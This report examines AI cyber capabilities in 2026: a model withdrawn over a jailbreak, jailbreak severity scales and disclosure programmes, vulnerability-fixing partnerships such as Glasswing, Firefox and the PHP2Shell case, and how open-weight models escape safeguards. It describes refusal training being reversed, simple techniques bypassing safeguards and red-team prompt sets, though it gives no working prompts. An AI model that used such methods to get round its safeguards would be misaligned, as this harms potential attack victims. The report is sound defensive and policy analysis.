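Anthropic's later tests weakened this case. Several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If attackers could get this help elsewhere, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop them.

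Those tests came from Anthropic, which had the most to gain from a reassuring result. They showed that other models could match what Fable 5 produced in Amazon's report, but the same technique might have worked on harder problems that only Fable 5 could solve. Anthropic said the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-level models. Outsiders would need to see the technique tested on difficult targets to judge that claim.

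Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but it gave no figures. If Anthropic's summary is accurate, the Commerce Department's own experts thought well of the safeguards that the department had treated as an emergency two weeks earlier. Both judgments could be right, since a strong system can still have one dangerous weakness, but it would have been better to get the experts' opinion before taking the models offline.

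The choice of export controls was also odd. A jailbreak works equally well for an American citizen, so a ban on foreign nationals doesn't match the danger. The order also covered Mythos 5, which only trusted partners could use. Those defenders lost access because of a weakness in safeguards that mattered mainly for the public version.

CNAS criticised the lack of any established process for such cases. It proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other developers' models and assess its severity. The government could then choose a proportionate response, such as requiring a patch or restricting access to verified users, and keep a complete shutdown for the worst cases.

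As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, rapid notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint work. These commitments leave open how serious a jailbreak must be before the government should step in.

### Agreeing on how severe a jailbreak is

In June the two sides had no common way to describe what Amazon had found. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale that it had been working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It scores each jailbreak on four points:

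| | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

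Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill at using language models. For example, a jailbreak might require a lot of experience with AI but produce results that would help even a professional hacker.

The sum of the four scores determines a provisional Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is.

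Assessors can raise the provisional level but can't lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer had no quick way to fix it, or if an attacker could combine it with another open weakness. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity.

The rating also depends on when someone finds the jailbreak. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used logging software. This would have been serious in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could have found the flaw. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same behaviour would get a capability score of zero.

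On Anthropic's account of the June case, Amazon's finding would probably be CJS-0 or close to it. But a jailbreak can still help an attacker even if a weaker model could eventually do the same thing. According to IT Brief New Zealand, a jailbreak can also count as severe under the framework if it materially reduces the time, expertise or resources an attacker needs. An assessor would therefore have to compare how much time, expertise and resources the same attack takes with different models, as well as whether it succeeds.

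Because the scale includes discoverability, publishing a jailbreak raises its score. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but it also gives developers a reason to prefer secrecy. Even if the finder keeps quiet, another team may have found the same jailbreak independently and told nobody.

CNAS proposed a slightly different scale, with separate scores for how dangerous the unlocked material is, how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, how widely available it is, and its depth, meaning whether it works for one exchange, a whole conversation or a long agent task. Anthropic's four scores don't measure depth separately, which is a weakness for cybersecurity because a serious attack usually takes many steps.

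By November the Frontier Model Forum was also working on the problem. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Forum proposed a rating system similar to CVSS, the standard system for scoring the severity of software vulnerabilities. The proposal covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which are close to three of Anthropic's four points.

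A common scale would help developers explain to governments why one jailbreak needs a fix within hours while another can wait. It wouldn't remove disagreement about individual cases. The experts who graded proofs of concept for Saebo and colleagues had a simpler choice and still often disagreed.

### Where to report a jailbreak

Many people who find jailbreaks don't work for a hired red team, and some of them report what they find through bug bounty programmes. For ordinary software, such programmes often lead to coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainer privately and publishes the details only after the maintainer has had time to fix the problem.

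Jailbreaks rarely get the same treatment, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Rich Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers. In August they wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete way to report jailbreaks.

Both companies run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers have to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept the company's judgement under criteria they can't see. Anthropic's rules prohibit participants from describing jailbreaks elsewhere without its express consent, even after the jailbreaks have been resolved. It is also unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may warn the other companies.

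After the June dispute, Anthropic launched a much more open programme on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers can also report it to other affected companies and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. But the programme doesn't pay, which may discourage people who would need weeks to find a serious jailbreak.

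Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic chose this openness because of government pressure, not because cyber jailbreaks are riskier than biological ones. The timing makes this plausible. Whatever the motive, the programme shows that a developer can accept reports without permanently silencing the people who make them.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. Google argues that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, so it prefers that users report them through the buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons and found no way to describe a method in detail or to learn whether anyone had acted on the report. They also dispute that fixes must take so long, because some defences can learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

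Reporting by email may be no better. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address to report a universal jailbreak, and included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Some secrecy is justified, because a jailbreak published before the developer has fixed it could help attackers immediately. But a few months of secrecy would usually be enough. A permanent ban on discussing a fixed jailbreak mainly protects the developer's reputation, and it may drive some researchers to post their findings on social media instead.

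### How independent are the testers?

Developers have a lot of influence over outside tests. OpenAI chose the four organisations that tested Astra, set the criteria for a serious jailbreak and published the result in its own system card without naming the organisations. A firm that hopes for a contract on the next model also has some incentive to stay on good terms with the company.

The testers had good reason not to hold back. Finding a serious jailbreak is good publicity for a red team, and OpenAI benefits if its contractors find a weakness before a criminal does. The greater danger is that the developer will handle the findings badly. Gleave says that even with FAR.AI's contacts, companies listen but dispute the severity of jailbreaks, decide for themselves when to fix them and don't guarantee that they will act.

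Developers also have reasons to rate jailbreaks as minor. They like to advertise that their models have withstood outside testing. A written record of a known danger could help someone sue them later, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of liability leads some companies to leave reports unanswered. This is speculation about motives, but it would be easier to dismiss if the companies published their grading criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals.

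Researchers can avoid this control by testing public models through ordinary accounts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI did this on a larger scale, testing four leading models under identical conditions. FAR.AI wanted to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. An estimated cost is easier to compare than a statement that testers found nothing serious.

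Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them, which combined simple public techniques, found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. A system card covering only one company's models would be unlikely to show such a large difference between developers.

Testers who work without a developer's permission have more freedom, but they can't see which safeguard blocked them. They may also break the developer's rules by probing for harmful answers, and may lose their accounts as a result. Legal protections for good-faith security research may not clearly cover jailbreaks.

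Government institutes don't depend on developers for income, but may still need their cooperation. The AI Security Institute couldn't confirm OpenAI's repairs to GPT-5.5 without a correctly configured version to test. CAISI belongs to the department that ordered the withdrawal of Fable 5, so its judgement of a jailbreak will be more credible if it publishes its evidence as well as its conclusion.

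Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would take in reports all year, grade them by a common standard and notify every affected company and the relevant authorities at the same time. The finder could publish after a limited period for repairs. The clearinghouse would also pay rewards from a fund financed by the developers and publish how quickly each one fixed its models.

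The template for reporting problems with AI models is CERT/CC, an American centre that has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI models into CERT/CC's existing process. The tool is at an early stage and still relies on developers choosing to respond.

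## Partnerships that help defenders find and fix flaws

AI developers also work with outside experts to repair ordinary software. A developer can run its best model on other people's code, but it can't do much with the results without help. The people who maintain a program know how its parts fit together and which parts an attacker can reach, so they are better at telling a real flaw from a false report. They also have the authority to change the code, and only the people who run the program can install the change.

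Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reported five findings in a scan of curl, a tool that many programs use to transfer data. Garrity (2026) writes in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and only one was a vulnerability.

### From a model's report to an installed fix

Suppose the web shop runs an open-source shopping-cart program, and a model that scans this program reports that any visitor can read other customers' orders. Several things have to happen before the shop is safe:

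1. Someone validates the report. They reproduce the problem on a test copy, check whether it is already known and judge how serious it is.
2. They tell the maintainers privately, which begins the process of coordinated disclosure. By convention, the finder publishes the details 90 days after the discovery or, if a patch comes out sooner, about 45 days after the patch.
3. The maintainers write a patch and check that it doesn't break anything else. Anthropic says this takes two weeks on average for a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview.
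4. They release the patch. Attackers can now compare the old code with the new to work out where the flaw was.
5. The shop's owner hears about the update and installs it.

AI has sped up finding flaws much more than the steps that follow. If a model produces 100 plausible reports a week about a project whose maintainers can handle 20, the backlog grows by 80 a week, and a better scanner makes it grow faster. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down because they need more time to design patches.

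False reports take up much of that time. Daubois (2026) writes in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that between 1 July and mid-October, the small team that protects the programming language PHP published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Ruling out a model's report of a crash that never happens takes as long as confirming a real bug. The team uses OpenAI's Daybreak Red to check proofs of concept and to group reports with the same cause, but a person makes every decision.

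### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026, is the largest of these partnerships for which detailed figures are public. Its 11 launch partners were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic promised them and the other participants up to $100 million in credits for Mythos Preview. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

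The project grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 in June. The new members came from more than 15 countries, and many ran or supplied power, water, healthcare and communications systems. In October, Anthropic moved existing members into the Specialized Access tier of its Cyber Verification Program.

By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, but Anthropic gave no matching total for fixes. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers.

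Anthropic published more detail on its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects. These were the figures for serious flaws on 22 May:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| The model rated the flaw high or critical | 6,202 |
| People had assessed the report | 1,752 |
| The flaw was real | 1,587 |
| People confirmed it as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had told the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers had fixed it | 75 |

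Of the assessed reports, 62.4% described flaws that were real and serious. Applying that share to all 6,202 reports gives about 3,900 serious flaws, matching Anthropic's estimate. This estimate could be too high if the assessors started with the most convincing reports.

The 530 disclosed flaws include 175 that only the model had rated. Some maintainers had asked for reports before they were checked, and Anthropic sent them 1,129 unchecked reports of all severities. Anthropic had made 1,596 disclosures in total at the time, according to a dashboard quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). If that total includes the unchecked reports, Anthropic left maintainers to validate about seven in ten disclosures.

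Maintainers had fixed only 97 of the 1,596, or 6%. Anthropic said the count was low because most of the reports were still early in the 90-day window, some patches had no public advisory and so were easy to miss, and maintainers were overloaded. It expected many more patches to arrive soon.

Later figures suggest that the 90-day window was only a small part of the explanation. Nearly five months into the project, Garrity found 202 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, about 8% of the flaws Anthropic had disclosed by then. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421, and Garrity could not reconcile the two counts. Even if all 421 fixes were for flaws disclosed by 22 May, maintainers had fixed only about a quarter of those flaws roughly three months later. Some fixes may be missing from both counts.

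Garrity also questioned Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of its assessed findings were real, because the ledger contained more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones. This comparison is a little unfair, since withdrawing a report is much quicker than fixing a flaw. The withdrawn findings made up 9% of the ledger, which is roughly consistent with Anthropic's rate, although maintainers may still reject some of the 2,096 findings not yet fixed.

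Garrity's evidence on severity is stronger. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity categories, while the maintainers put only 51.3% there. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, but his figures come from Anthropic's ledger. When a model is reported to have found thousands of "critical" flaws, it therefore matters who rated them.

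The security expert Bruce Schneier was harsher. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he called the project "a fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic wanted people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic replies that publishing details of unfixed flaws would put users in danger. This is a good reason for delay, but it means outsiders can check only the small part of the work that is finished. That part includes the discovery of a flaw that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

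### Firefox

In April 2026, Mozilla released version 150 of its Firefox browser with fixes for 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes this work and is one of the most complete published accounts of how a software maker used these models.

Mozilla had tried older models, such as GPT-4, on its code, but they produced too many false alarms. In February, Anthropic sent Mozilla a first set of flaws. After fixing them, Mozilla built a harness (software that gives a model tools and instructions) on top of its existing fuzzing system, which feeds a program strange inputs to see whether it crashes. Each copy of the model examined one file on its own temporary machine. It had to write and run a test case that triggered the suspected flaw, so guesses that didn't work in practice rarely reached an engineer.

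The engineers then had to remove duplicates, judge severity, write and review patches, and release the fixes. Mozilla first ran the harness with Claude Opus 4.6. It could switch to Mythos Preview as soon as it had access because the rest of the process was in place.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating usually means that visiting a web page could trigger the flaw, not that anyone had built a working attack. Mozilla rates flaws by how the program crashes and assumes that a determined attacker could exploit them, which leaves more time for repairs. Most of these flaws would not be enough to take over a computer because Firefox has several layers of protection. Mozilla's logs also contained many failed attempts to escape the browser's sandbox by a method that an earlier redesign had blocked.

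In April, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Besides the 271, Mozilla found 111 itself, some with Mythos Preview or other models, and outsiders reported 41. More than 100 people contributed code, and Mozilla described long working days.

Mozilla had big advantages over a typical open-source project: paid engineers who knew the code, testing tools built up over years, and its own way of delivering updates to users. These helped it turn a large number of findings into fixes within weeks. The 271 figure is also more useful than Glasswing's 10,000 because it counts repairs.

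Even so, the clean-up was incomplete. By November, OpenAI's researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 more high-severity flaws. Some may have been in new code, but Mozilla had said in May that some old flaws remained. A clean scan by one model is therefore weak evidence that the next model will find nothing, so defenders will have to scan again as models improve.

### Tools from OpenAI and Google

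OpenAI's Aardvark, renamed Codex Security in March 2026, is meant to cover more of this process in one product. It reads a project's code and writes a description of what an attacker might want and how they might get it. It then checks the existing code and each new change against that description, tries to trigger any suspected flaw in an isolated environment, and proposes a patch for a person to review.

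In an early OpenAI test, Aardvark found 92% of the known or planted flaws in the code. When OpenAI relaunched the tool as Codex Security, the company reported that it had examined 1.2 million code changes in 30 days and found 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity problems. OpenAI didn't say how many of these problems customers had confirmed or fixed, so the figures are comparable to the first row of the Glasswing table.

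Google has separate tools for finding and fixing flaws. Big Sleep, from Google DeepMind and Google's Project Zero team, searches for unknown vulnerabilities. In July 2025, Google said it had used Big Sleep, with clues from its threat intelligence team, to find a flaw in the database software SQLite that only attackers knew about and were preparing to exploit. This is an unusually direct example of a defender using AI to act before an attack, though the evidence comes from Google.

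CodeMender, which Google DeepMind announced in October 2025, writes patches and tests whether they cause new problems. Human researchers review each patch before Google sends it to a project. In its first six months, CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, including one with 4.5 million lines of code. It can also rewrite code to protect against a class of flaws at once. Other tools have produced thousands of findings, but a reviewed patch leaves the maintainer with much less work than a report does.

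These companies also support outside work, mostly through access to their own models. Anthropic's credits for Glasswing were worth up to 25 times its cash donations. OpenAI has run a cybersecurity grant programme since 2023, added $10 million in API credits in February 2026 and has since promised far more in subsidised Daybreak access. Credits can help people write patches as well as find flaws, but they don't replace the wages a volunteer loses by taking time off work.

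OpenAI's Patch the Planet addresses this problem more directly. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs* that the programme launched in June as part of Daybreak. It brings security firms as well as models to open-source projects, so experts can validate a flaw before the maintainers have to deal with it.

### Expert advice and shared warnings

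OpenAI intended its Frontier Risk Council of experienced defenders to advise the company on where useful help ends and misuse begins. It planned to use their advice in its tests and safeguards.

Rival developers in the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If one company bans a group of attackers, the group can move to another company's model. If the first company shares how the group behaves, the second has a chance of recognising it.

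There is little public evidence of results from either body. The Forum has produced a proposed scale for rating jailbreaks, but this doesn't show whether shared warnings have stopped any attacks. The Forum could publish the number of accounts its members have banned because of each other's warnings, which would be more informative and wouldn't help attackers. OpenAI could list which of the council's recommendations it has accepted and rejected.

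### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP runs on roughly 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released emergency patches for two flaws, known as PHP2Shell, that let an outsider run code on a server under certain conditions. The flaws were in the parts of PHP that manage memory and handle errors, both of which nearly every web request uses.

According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024 while fixing a problem from an outside audit. Nobody knew a practical way to exploit it. The possible fixes risked breaking existing websites, creating new ways to crash servers or forcing changes on many other projects. The security team, which worked by consensus, couldn't agree on a fix and repeatedly stopped and restarted the work. The foundation later called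 the delay "a structural failure".

AI-assisted research ended this hesitation. The security firm Calif began an audit under Patch the Planet on 30 July, and on 11 August one of its researchers reported a way to exploit the flaw. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security company Wiz reported it on 24 August. From 11 August, fixing the flaw was the top priority for everyone working on security at the foundation.

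The case is a good argument for giving maintainers access to proof-of-concept work. The maintainers had suspected the flaw for two years, but the fix became urgent only after someone demonstrated an attack. The foundation had also scanned PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in the year but doesn't credit that scan with the discovery, which is another reason not to rely on a single model or search.

For the next ten weeks, the maintainers prepared the patches while OpenAI, Wiz, Cloudflare and others helped set up protections. Large web hosts and software distributors received the fix in advance. Krazit (2026) described this in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* as in some ways a model of cooperation between researchers and AI companies, until it broke down at the end.

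On 20 October, two days before the planned release, the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that one person who spread the news hadn't known about the restrictions. Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack and deleted it, but copies spread. The foundation brought the release forward by a day. It couldn't release the patches at once because the fix was still being packaged, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026).

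Early on 21 October, the software distributor Chainguard published the fix for its own customers before the official release. The foundation protested that any attacker could now study the fix while other PHP users were still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that reports of exploits justified the decision. Barnes (2026) disputed those reports in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*. The foundation had examined several supposed exploits the evening before and found none that worked.

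However, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded at least one attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, three days before the leak, so the leak can't have caused it. This gives some support to Lorenc's view that waiting was dangerous, but not to a release that protected one company's customers first, because every PHP user needed the fix if attacks had already begun.

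On the day of the release, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators trying to work out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had been installed. Arghire reports mass activity by attackers soon after the release.

Yet the expected wave of successful break-ins had not come by the end of the month. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, concluded that coordinated disclosure had worked. The numbers and the video had leaked, but most attackers still lacked a working method, and the largest hosts had already had time to prepare. Whittaker also thought defenders had been lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit.

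In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The low number of known break-ins could mean either that the danger was smaller than people feared or that the early patches and temporary shutdowns worked. Since Calif had demonstrated a full attack against PHP's default settings on a common type of server, taking an important website offline for a few hours seems a reasonable precaution.

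### Does early access favour defenders?

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that defenders benefit from getting powerful models first, and the PHP case partly supports this. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports OpenAI's claim that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. The first known attempt to exploit the flaws came more than two months after Calif's report, which fits the claim but can't prove it. Whittaker notes that the attackers may have stolen the details or found the flaws independently.

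A head start protects people only if it lasts longer than the whole process from discovering a flaw to installing the fix. The head start can be long enough for a single flaw. Anthropic expected rivals to match Mythos Preview in 6 to 12 months, and the PHP maintainers released a public patch 71 days after Calif's report.

Anthropic's higher count is 421 fixes in about five months, or roughly 84 a month. At that rate, repairing the estimated 3,900 serious flaws in open-source code would take nearly four years, even if every fix went to a serious flaw. Maintainers may get faster, but capable models, including open-weight ones, are spreading in the meantime.

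Unfixed flaws also don't stay secret for long when many people search with similar tools. Three teams reported the main PHP problem within two weeks of each other. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so somebody else had evidently found them first. An attacker could find unfixed flaws the same way, so it is risky to accumulate many undisclosed findings.

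Early access works best for organisations that own their code, can afford to fix it and control the updates. Mozilla is one example, and so are the companies that used Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Over a much longer period, open-source maintainers fixed 97 of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The two figures also use different definitions of a flaw, so the gap in speed may be smaller than it looks.

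The volunteers are in a difficult position because their work mostly benefits others. Whittaker writes that reports to PHP are increasing while the number of contributors stays about the same, and that large technology companies don't pay for their share of usage. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* reports that the project has only one full-time employee. Contractors and volunteers do much of the remaining work.

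More money seems to help. In May, the PHP Foundation (2026) announced a grant for security work from Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project that has also received money from Anthropic. The foundation then set up a new security team and brought in two more developers. It says that several people could not have worked full time on the October fixes without its funding.

AI companies have a commercial interest in how people see these partnerships. Free credits introduce large organisations to a product they may later pay for. A high count of flaws is good advertising, which gives the companies a reason to emphasise discoveries over repairs. But the flaws are real enough that Mozilla fixed hundreds of them in its own code and the PHP maintainers dropped other work to deal with two.

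In June, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the fixes installed. Many Glasswing partners were already using Mythos Preview to write patches and check new code before release. Checking new code is especially valuable because a flaw caught before release needs no embargo or emergency update.

Old software will remain a problem even if patches become quick and easy to write. The October patches covered PHP 8.2 and later, and the project no longer updates older versions. Greig cites an analysis by VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no longer receive updates. Cisco Talos estimated that about half of all vulnerable PHP systems might never get a patch. The owners of those systems will have to upgrade to a supported version,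 put a protective service in front of the server or take it offline.

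## What safeguards on closed models cannot reach

Someone looking for PHP servers that will never get the patch can download an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented computers. They don't need an account with OpenAI or Anthropic, and neither company sees their requests.

### What disappears with the developer's servers

Most of the safeguards covered so far work only while the developer controls the computer that runs the model:

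| Safeguard | Model on the developer's servers | Model on someone else's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and access levels | The developer decides who may use what | Anyone with the files has full access |
| Classifiers | They check requests and answers | They run only if the owner installs them |
| Monitoring and bans | The developer can spot patterns and close accounts | The developer sees nothing and has no account to close |
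| Updates and withdrawal | The developer can change or remove the model for everyone | Existing copies keep working |
| Refusal training | Users can't alter it | The owner can train it away |

In June, Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone while it trained a new classifier, but no developer can switch off copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

A downloaded model comes with its trained refusals, but the developer can't lock them while leaving the rest of the model editable, because both depend on the same weights. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes refusal training as often easy to reverse.

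Attackers may not need to go to that trouble. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of the institute's tasks, but it complied after a few repeated attempts. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave it.

Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, took more precautions with GLM-5.3 in August. Baptista and Chen report that it added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Someone who downloads the model can leave out the screening and monitoring. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never worked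 against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but their result fits what others found with earlier open models.

As a safeguard before release, Z.ai also held back its model's weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is enough to find some flaws but rarely enough to fix them. The PHP maintainers, for example, needed ten weeks to fix two flaws.

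### Scale AI's comparison

Scale AI sells red teaming to AI developers, businesses and public bodies. In November 2026 it published a comparison of how readily six models help with attacks. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a set of 1,849 human-written prompts. They cover eight kinds of attacker capability, from reconnaissance to data theft, and use 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Each prompt is a single message with no follow-up.

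In Scale's September test, a language model judged an answer to be a violation if it was oriented toward attack and specific enough to act on. The leading open-weight model produced violations on 44% of the prompts, or about 814. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%, or fewer than 19 prompts each.

Scale has a commercial interest in showing that models differ and that developers need this kind of testing. But the gap between open and closed models is too large to be due to chance, and the AI Security Institute and SaferAI also found that open models refused few requests. If Scale tested the closed models through their ordinary services, classifiers probably did much of the blocking.

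These percentages don't measure how much damage an attacker could do. For a single request:

P(useful help) = P(model answers) × P(answer works, given that the model answers)

Scale's violation rate roughly measures the first probability, that the model complies. A model that readily writes broken exploits would therefore score worse than one that refuses almost everything but produces one excellent exploit. Someone who removes an open model's refusals can also push the first probability towards 1, so 44% is not an upper limit, and the danger then depends on the model's skill.

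Scale itself advises testing a model as a coding agent that writes and runs code, and having cyber experts judge whether the result is dangerous. The comparison used single messages and an automated judge instead.

### How many months behind?

Researchers often express the difference in skill as the lag between the release of a closed model and that of an open one that performs about as well. The AI Security Institute estimated this lag in July and returned to the question on 8 December in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used the research group Epoch AI's own index of cyber skill to place GLM-5.3.

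| Open model | Test | Comparable closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks (AI Security Institute) | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks (AI Security Institute) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber index (Barry) | The best of 6–7 months earlier | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | New simulated networks (AI Security Institute) | Claude Mythos 5 | 4–5 months |

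The last lag follows from the release dates. Together, the results suggest that open models are about four to seven months behind in cyber skill. In the institute's internal tests of models from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

Open models seem to be closer to closed models in general ability than in cyber ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on a general measure. Estimates based on general benchmarks may therefore understate defenders' lead.

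K3.1 Pro achieved its December result even though Moonshot had filtered cyberattack material out of its training. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that the model completed an attack on a small simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for Mythos 5. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once, and Mythos 5 came close but failed. Ten attempts are too few to say which model is better, and no human defenders were active. K3.1 Pro never refused, and each success cost about $42.

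Neither model solved Zero Energy, the range that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved in every completed run. A few months can therefore make a big difference to what a model can do. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in July on a test where top American models averaged 76.2%.

The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February estimate that the length of tasks models can complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months ahead can handle tasks 1.8 times as long (2^(4/4.7)), and a model seven months ahead can handle tasks 2.8 times as long.

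### How long early access lasts

Anthropic had expected rivals to take 6 to 12 months to match Mythos Preview. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights in less than five months, and Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that comparable models had "now arrived".

That may be a little early. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. The case is stronger for K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November.

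If open models continue to lag closed ones by four to seven months, one could match GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, between early January and early April 2027. Martin cites a forecast from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that open models will probably match today's best closed models in 2027.

For an individual flaw, defenders may have much less time. Mozilla's fixes become public before the Firefox update reaches users. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build exploits for six Firefox releases. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) puts the cost at roughly $1,000 per working exploit. In one case, an attacker could take files from a user's computer just by getting the user to visit a web page.

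An open model may be able to find a flaw it couldn't have found by itself if the fix reveals where to look. A defender's head start on that flaw effectively ends when the fix becomes public, and anyone slow to install the update is exposed from then on. Flaws still waiting to be patched when open models can find them unaided will be exposed too.

### The Five Eyes warning

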